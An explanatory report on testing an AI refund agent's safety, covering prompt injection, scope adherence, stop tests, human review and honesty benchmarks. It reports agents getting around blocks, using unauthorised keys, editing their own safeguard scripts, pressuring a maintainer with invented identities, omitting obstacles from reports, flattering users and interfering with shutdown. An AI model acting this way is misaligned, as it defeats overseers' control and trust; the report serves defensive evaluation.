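Developers run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI considers this test saturated, meaning that scores have almost no room to improve. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so practice against similar attacks may explain part of the score. A single percentage also cannot show the unevenness that McCauley found.

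### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

The added line on the invoice is a prompt injection, which OpenAI calls "indirect" because the attacker isn't the user. On OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model failed to resist fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once.

The arithmetic for clean trials applies here too. If attempts are independent, a failure rate of 1% per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance is 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. The bank would face different attacks from the ones OpenAI ran internally, so these percentages illustrate the effect of repetition but do not forecast the bank's risk.

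OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, run 1,810 of its attacks on Astra. The attacks covered programming, tool use and operating a computer, and were meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are much higher than 0.21%, partly because they cover 15 attempts instead of one.

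The bank can't tell from the 15-attempt figure how often attacks would succeed after 100 attempts. If every scenario were equally hard, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker would have a 45% chance over 100. If the attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the chance would stay at 8.5%. The real figure is probably somewhere between 8.5% and 45%. A vendor can narrow the range by publishing results for several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI did for 1, 10 and 15. The bank can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many claims and attachments it accepts from each customer.

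OpenAI tested a related danger by giving agents a browsing task and a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs, and OpenAI observed none of the specified improper actions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would follow such instructions during ordinary browsing.

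### Tests of scope adherence

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody gives it a conflicting instruction, because it may respond to an obstacle in its task by doing something nobody authorised. For example, the refund agent might lack permission to see a customer's second account and look for another way to access it.

OpenAI tested this by placing models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Some runs also included a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that specifies when the agent must stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. OpenAI measured how often each kind of unwanted outcome occurred:

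| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to a bank. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, but Sol still made more than Astra, whose rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%. The result shows that an agent with written instructions to ask first will sometimes fail to ask. However, OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the bank should not expect 4.3% of its own refunds to be unauthorised.

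Other tests examined what models do when they are blocked. In the first, an error message or a policy restriction prevented the model from continuing its task. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the second, another model had just rejected an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

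The third test followed the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test infrastructure that the models had no authority to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI gives the figures as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, and advertises the result as a reason to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". But the system card describes the test as limited evidence about other tasks, because it covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise.

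The best published evidence about everyday work comes from a replay of 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. Each model continued from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged bad behaviour and rated it from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

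In one of the level 3 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages as that service. The user had not authorised it to use the key. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to models assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. It warns that the replay is better evidence of how models behave in its own offices than with customers, whose tasks differ.

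### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents seriously exceeding their permitted scope in one of its own security exercises. The exercise, described in AISI's August *Incident Report*, required agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

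In the worst case, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that they did not break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which AISI ran them.

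Ten runs in 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. They were not entirely independent, so the interval is too narrow. One agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. With so few runs, Sol's 3% is a rough estimate, with an interval from 0.5% to about 14%.

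AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. A human security tester would know that permission to attack one network does not include permission to deceive strangers, even if nobody had told them not to contact outsiders. Still, we do not know how much of the problem clearer instructions would solve.

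### The simulation of September 2026

On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation that placed models in a simulated security exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated all the responses, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

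OpenAI's system card reports lower figures from AISI's tests of Astra. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The card and AISI's publication may count different runs or different behaviour, so 29.2% and 0.4% can't be read as a before-and-after comparison. Within the card's own figures, clearer wording reduced the violation rate by a factor of thirty, but with 500 runs the true rate under the clearer wording could be as high as 1.4%.

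Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes went ahead because of this, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A bank could easily create the same problem if its software answers every request for approval with "Thank you, we will look into this", because the agent may treat that message as approval.

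Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test with the planted answer but worse in AISI's simulation. One possible reason is that AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have failed at some attacks that Astra could finish. But AISI also reports that Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The two tests also offered different temptations, a planted answer in OpenAI's and an open internet in AISI's. The claim that Astra is "better at staying within scope" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the test.

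AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act toward real targets.

### What it means that the safeguards were off

AISI ran both tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These filters look for harmful hacking activity and block it. Customers normally get the model with the filters on, and AISI says the configurations in its July tests are not commercially available. So 8% and 29.2% are not failure rates for products on sale. The tests also don't show how many of the attacks the filters would have stopped, because nobody ran the same exercises with them on.

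The results still matter to customers because, if a filter misses something, the next defence is the model's own restraint, which is unreliable under these conditions. OpenAI has also added monitoring outside the model for unauthorised behaviour wherever customers use Astra with tools.

The cyber filters are nearly irrelevant to the refund agent because they aren't meant to block an €80 refund that the bank's policy forbids. The tests with the filters off may be more relevant, but they involve hacking exercises, and a model that crosses boundaries in those may or may not do so in customer service. Only a test of the bank's own system can show whether it does.

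OpenAI ran its tests of obstacles and the planted answer without its production safeguards too, so Astra's zeros on them, which are good results, apply to the model under test conditions and not to the complete product.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports that the model was worse than its predecessor at accurately reporting what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that in OpenAI's tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

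The new model was better in another respect: it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Jain said the balance between persistence and staying in scope was hard to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Users complain when an agent gives up at the first error message, but an agent trained to get past errors may not distinguish a technical fault from an access restriction. The two failings Jain named also make each other worse. A bank can correct an unauthorised refund if the agent reports it, but may never notice one that the agent leaves out of its summary.

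None of these three reports gives a failure rate, so they don't show how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. OpenAI's decision to hold back a product over scope adherence is some evidence that its internal tests affect what it releases.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and businesses can already use it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model's documents follow customers' templates more closely, which is a claim about steerability. The system card is more relevant to scope. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when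 reporting their work". This resembles one of the problems that stopped GPT-6.1, though OpenAI evidently judged it acceptable this time.

Mowshowitz is unconvinced by the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. AISI's September figures are for GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for GPT-6.2.

### Limits in the model and limits in software

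All the rates so far measure how well a model keeps to limits by itself. Training, the deployer's instructions and a confirmation policy depend on the model doing this, because they influence what it tries to do. The bank's payment ceiling blocks larger payments even if the model attempts them.

These limits need different evidence. If the model itself enforces a limit, the bank needs many trials to estimate how often it fails, and that rate may change with the next version. If software enforces the limit, the bank can inspect the code and permissions and try amounts on either side of the threshold, and the result should still hold if the model changes. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that good containment should not depend on a model respecting its boundaries.

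A second model that reviews the agent's actions falls between the two. It operates outside the agent but makes its own mistakes. In the test of rejected actions, OpenAI deliberately misconfigured the reviewing system, and Sol exploited the gaps in 0.3% of runs.

Software limits can also be incomplete. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

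An agent may be able to change the limit itself. In one case from OpenAI's replay, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main copy. Astra edited the script that contained the safeguard to permit an exception, then tried to use that exception. Because the agent could rewrite the safeguard, the safeguard worked only if the agent left it alone.

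The refund agent should therefore have no permission to edit the payment tool or its settings. The bank should also keep the payment system's keys where the agent can't read them, since an agent that finds a key could pay customers directly and bypass the €100 ceiling.

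## Can people stop it, correct it and keep it from changing?

The refund agent will sometimes go wrong in ways the payment ceiling doesn't catch. The bank must then be able to stop it, fix the problem, and be sure that the repaired agent won't change afterwards. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on controllability, breaks intervention into steps.

### Taking control

To be controllable under TS 8200, a system must be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out commands that change that state. An agent that displays only "working" fails the first requirement, because an employee can't tell whether a payment is half made. The specification also treats the part that exercises control as separate from the AI, so training a model to stop when asked is not enough.

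People intervene at *control points*, such as a switch, a software function or a channel that receives signals. In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. If the refund agent releases a complaint before an employee picks it up, nobody is handling it. If the employee starts before the agent has released it, both may pay the customer.

A transfer takes time, energy and other resources, and it can have side effects. For the bank, it mostly takes the minutes an employee needs to read the case while the customer waits. The employee may also not know what the agent has promised, and the agent may have no record that it is no longer responsible for the case.

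The ISO/IEC specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. So an agent that has stopped is still in an unsafe state if nobody knows whether its last payment went out. A system is "out of control" when it can't receive or execute commands, so a broken connection is enough to put it in that state. The specification also covers verification, which includes functional and non-functional tests of the controls, and validation, some of which is retrospective.

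### A stop test

The bank can turn this into a test with three measures:

- the time from the stop command until the agent takes no further action;
- the number and value of the effects that occur after the command;
- the share of affected accounts that staff can restore to their earlier state, and how long that takes.

The bank should run the test on a copy of its systems. It should give the stop command at random moments and also at deliberately awkward ones, such as between a debit and a credit, while the network is down, or just after the agent has handed work to another program. The slowest stop matters more than the average, because emergencies tend to come when something else has already failed. As with refunds, 300 stops without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1% of stops fail under the tested conditions.

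At 10,000 requests a day, the agent handles about seven a minute. If stopping it takes five minutes, up to 35 more refunds could go out, worth as much as €3,500. A stop could also interrupt a payment between its debit and its credit. The bank can prevent this by making each payment an *atomic operation*, which TS 8200 defines as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform.

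A stop command failed in a widely reported incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

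This is one user's account, so it can't establish how often such failures happen, but it illustrates the difference between two kinds of stop command. The messages Yue sent from her phone worked only if the agent acted on them. Ending the program on the host computer did not depend on the agent. The bank should test both routes separately and rely on the second.

Chatbots without tools can fail a stop test too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, cites the companion chatbot Replika, which continued or intensified its unsolicited sexual advances after users explicitly rejected them.

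### What a stop button cannot undo

A stop button usually ends one process on one computer. An email that the refund agent has already sent stays in the customer's inbox, and a payment that has reached another bank comes back only if that bank or the customer returns it. Other programs may also continue the work if the agent has scheduled a task for midnight or copied a customer's file to a service that the button does not control. The accounts that one agent left online in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise also remained after its run ended.

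The bank therefore has to plan for recovery before an action takes effect. It could hold every refund for an hour, so that a stop also cancels the payments still waiting. It could give each task an identification number, which any further programs the task starts would inherit, and make the stop button revoke all permissions issued under that number. The bank has no good way to recall letters once they are sent, so it can only delay them beforehand or correct them afterwards.

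### Whether an agent has reason to avoid being stopped

Researchers have also asked whether a system that pursues a goal would try to prevent people from stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) considers agents that learn from rewards. If interruptions reduce such an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling its stop button. The paper formally defines "safe interruptibility" and proves that some learning methods already have it. One of these, Q-learning, updates its estimates using the best available next action, even when an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken, needs a small change to become safely interruptible.

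*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the agent gives a refund a 60% chance of doing €10 of good and a 40% chance of doing €10 of harm. Acting at once is worth €2 on average. Waiting is worth €6 if the employee always judges correctly, because the harmful refunds never go out. If the employee is right only with probability *q*, waiting is worth

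0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

This exceeds €2 only when *q* is above 0.6. An agent that is certain the refund does good can learn nothing from the employee, so if he is ever wrong, it does better by disabling the switch. In this model, the agent leaves the switch alone because it is unsure of its goal and treats the person's decision as evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error.

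These results concern idealised agents that maximise a defined quantity, and it is unclear how well they describe a language model trained on text and feedback. In experiments in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish a task. The main objection to reading this as an attempt to stay on is that their instructions conflicted, so they may have been obeying the order to finish. The bank can avoid relying on either interpretation by putting the switch where the agent has no permission to access it.

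### The arithmetic of human review

Many vendors reassure customers that "a human is in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual meaning, which is that a person approves each decision. This matches the closest of the three forms of oversight that the EU's expert group described. The bank still needs to know how many bad actions that person stops.

Suppose a smaller version of the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 1%, or 20, are bad. Human reviewers see a random quarter of all actions, so they see about 5 of the bad ones. If they catch 80% of those, they stop about 4, or a fifth of the day's bad actions, and about 16 go through.

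The share of bad actions that reviewers see matters as much as their skill. Even perfect reviewers would stop only the 5 of 20 bad actions they see. If the bank sent them the riskiest quarter of actions instead, and that quarter contained 16 of the bad ones, its actual reviewers would stop about 13. False alarms matter too, because wrongly blocking 5% of the 495 good actions reviewers see would make about 25 customers a day wait for no reason.

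### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 80% is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's programming agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

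If the bank's reviewers caught 13.6% of bad actions, they would stop fewer than one a day. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify replacing routine human approval with a second model that automatically blocks risky actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected only 6 commands that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%.

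The automatic check did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded what an employee wanted. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

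Errors are harder to notice when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers had been told that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so reviewers' confidence is a poor test of a review process.

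Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether programmers had fixed the hidden defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the alertness after a mistake wears off quickly.

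Experts miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The bank's complaints staff may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but only a test on their own work can show that.

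Better displays may not help people oversee agents much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% it published earlier. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. The bank could therefore ask employees to approve a refund policy for each type of complaint and individually review only the cases outside it.

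Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who set rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided on each action separately. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. The second group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

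Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so customers' satisfaction with their control is weak evidence of how much control they have. The result has weaknesses, though. Some participants in the rule-writing group joined later, without random assignment, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan also counted an action as excessive if the task had not called for it, even when users were happy to have it. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which doesn't suggest they were inattentive.

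Experienced users often stop approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from another Anthropic study, in which new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they watched the work and corrected it. This approach suits programming, where people can often reverse a change, better than payments. The study counted interruptions but did not count the errors that should have led users to interrupt.

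The programming-tool company Cursor reports that with its automatic reviewer, only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. A vendor could still call that a human in the loop. To check such a claim, the bank should slip known bad refunds into the normal queue, at a realistic rate and on an ordinary working day, and count how many the reviewers stop before the money leaves. The reviewers who caught nine in ten planted errors in the bank's earlier test were checking a sample at their own pace, and may do worse when customers are waiting. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and this count would show whether they do.

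### Changes made by the provider

Even a well-supervised agent can change without the bank doing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April and finished about a day later. According to the company, its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release checked for flattery.

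OpenAI had good control over its product in this case, since it could restore the earlier version for everyone. ChatGPT's users had much less control, because the model changed under the same name and they had to wait for OpenAI to change it back. A business that uses a model through a programming interface can often choose a dated version, which the provider promises not to change. The software around it, such as filters, may still change.

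In August 2026 Anthropic changed the controls themselves. It announced on 7 August that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would use the automatic check by default instead of asking users to approve actions. Users and administrators who had already chosen a setting kept it. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing the default. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the new default is safer for most users. But a company whose procedures required an employee to approve every command, and which had not chosen a setting, had one week to notice that new sessions would no longer ask for approval by default.

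A customer can turn control over change into terms that it can check:

- **Version.** The contract names a dated model version and lists which other parts, such as filters and default settings, the provider may change.
- **Notice.** The period is long enough to repeat the tests. If five employees each review 100 refunds a day, checking 3,400 takes seven working days, so a week's notice is too short.
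- **Retirement.** The provider gives a date until which the version will remain available. The bank's test results expire on that date too.
- **Logs.** For each action, the bank's own records show the model version, the instructions, the tools used, and who approved it. Without these, staff can't tell whether an error began with an update.
- **Exit.** The bank can move its work to another model or back to employees. It can rehearse this, as it rehearses a stop, by switching for a day and measuring the delay and the errors.

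The bank should also run a fixed set of old complaints through the agent every day. A sudden difference in the results would reveal many unannounced changes, but the bank would need other evidence to prove which model the provider is serving.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A bank that wants to prevent such changes can download an open model and run it on its own machines. The choice affects several kinds of control at once:

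| | Hosted by the provider | Downloaded by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The provider decides, within the contract | The bank decides |
| Return to an earlier version | Possible while the provider still offers it | Possible as long as the bank keeps the files and software |
| Retirement | The provider sets the date | The bank can continue, possibly without support |
| Recall of a faulty release | The provider can replace it for everyone | The developer can't recall copies; each customer must act |
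| Filters and monitoring | The provider usually supplies some | The bank must supply its own |

Downloading the model gives the bank the strongest protection against unwanted change. The bank can calculate a *checksum*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file, and check that it still matches before each start. It can also restore last month's system exactly if it has saved the instructions, tools and supporting software along with the model.

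The same permanence is a disadvantage when the model has a fault. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update from all users within days, but the developer of a downloadable model can only publish a corrected version, which customers may not install. If an attacker finds a prompt injection that works on the bank's copy, it will keep working until the bank's own staff act. A small bank without staff who can do this may be better off using a hosted model with a fixed version, and keeping a regularly tested downloaded model to replace it when the provider retires it.

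## What can be measured under the word trustworthy?

A bank that can stop its refund agent and keep it on a fixed version still has to decide how far to rely on what the agent tells customers. Researchers have tests for narrower properties that sellers include under the word "trustworthy": factual accuracy, calibration, honesty, robustness to rewording, refusal of harmful requests, equal treatment of groups, and protection of private data. A model can do well on some and badly on others, and nobody has a test for trustworthiness as a whole.

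### Factual accuracy

Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Testers usually measure it with short questions that have one known answer. SimpleQA has 4,326 of them, including one about when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran it on four leading models of 2025. They published each model's accuracy and a second score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The other columns of this table follow from those two figures:

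| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but the second-fewest wrong answers, because it declined a third of the questions. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is less useful for identifying the best model than for showing that a less accurate model can give fewer wrong answers.

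GPT-5.5, a newer model, shows the same divergence. It answered 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a record at the time, according to the website Live in the Future, which takes its figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The main weakness of these tests is that they cover general knowledge. A model that answers questions about Mexican history correctly may still misstate the bank's appeal deadline. A model that can't identify Santa Anna may state the deadline correctly because the bank put it in the instructions.

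### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give a model no points for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to train it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

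Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), so a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam but decline to answer elsewhere when it is unsure.

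A 2026 paper shows how the choice of score can discourage a developer from reducing errors. In the experiment, a model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, GPT-5 therefore loses seven points by using this method. If the leaderboard also subtracts 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score per question rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

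The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but still not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking step, so each would have done better by declining every question.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which version of a model scores higher, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing benchmarks cause. Kalai and colleagues identify another cause. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training, before anyone has graded it. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model that declines to answer when it should in the test may not do so in ordinary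 use.

### Calibration

To decline the right questions, a model needs confidence that matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Testers can group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and combine the gaps into a *calibration error*.

They also use the *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than an overconfident one. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence is always 60% scores 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and whose confidence is always 100% scores 0.10.

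*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real models. It used correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while calibration error's was only 0.20. A vendor that reports a better Brier score may therefore just have a more accurate model.

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has low calibration error, but its confidence scores don't help the bank decide which answers to check.

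Most customers see a model's confidence in words instead of percentages, and the wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a useful warning, but answers without one are still often wrong. Only 27 of 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A customer with two open disputes who asks the refund agent for "my deadline" could easily get the deadline for the wrong dispute.

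### Honesty

Honesty is different from accuracy. Suppose the refund agent consistently gives the appeal deadline as 30 days when the true figure is 60. That answer is honest but wrong. The agent would be dishonest if it switched to 60 because a customer was angry and wanted more time, even though 60 is correct.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this distinction. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that somebody will accept it as true. By "belief" they mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, which avoids the question of whether models have beliefs as people do. Each of the 1,500 test cases works as follows:

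1. The tester gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly.
3. Another language model reduces each answer to a value, such as "yes" or "11.4%".
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

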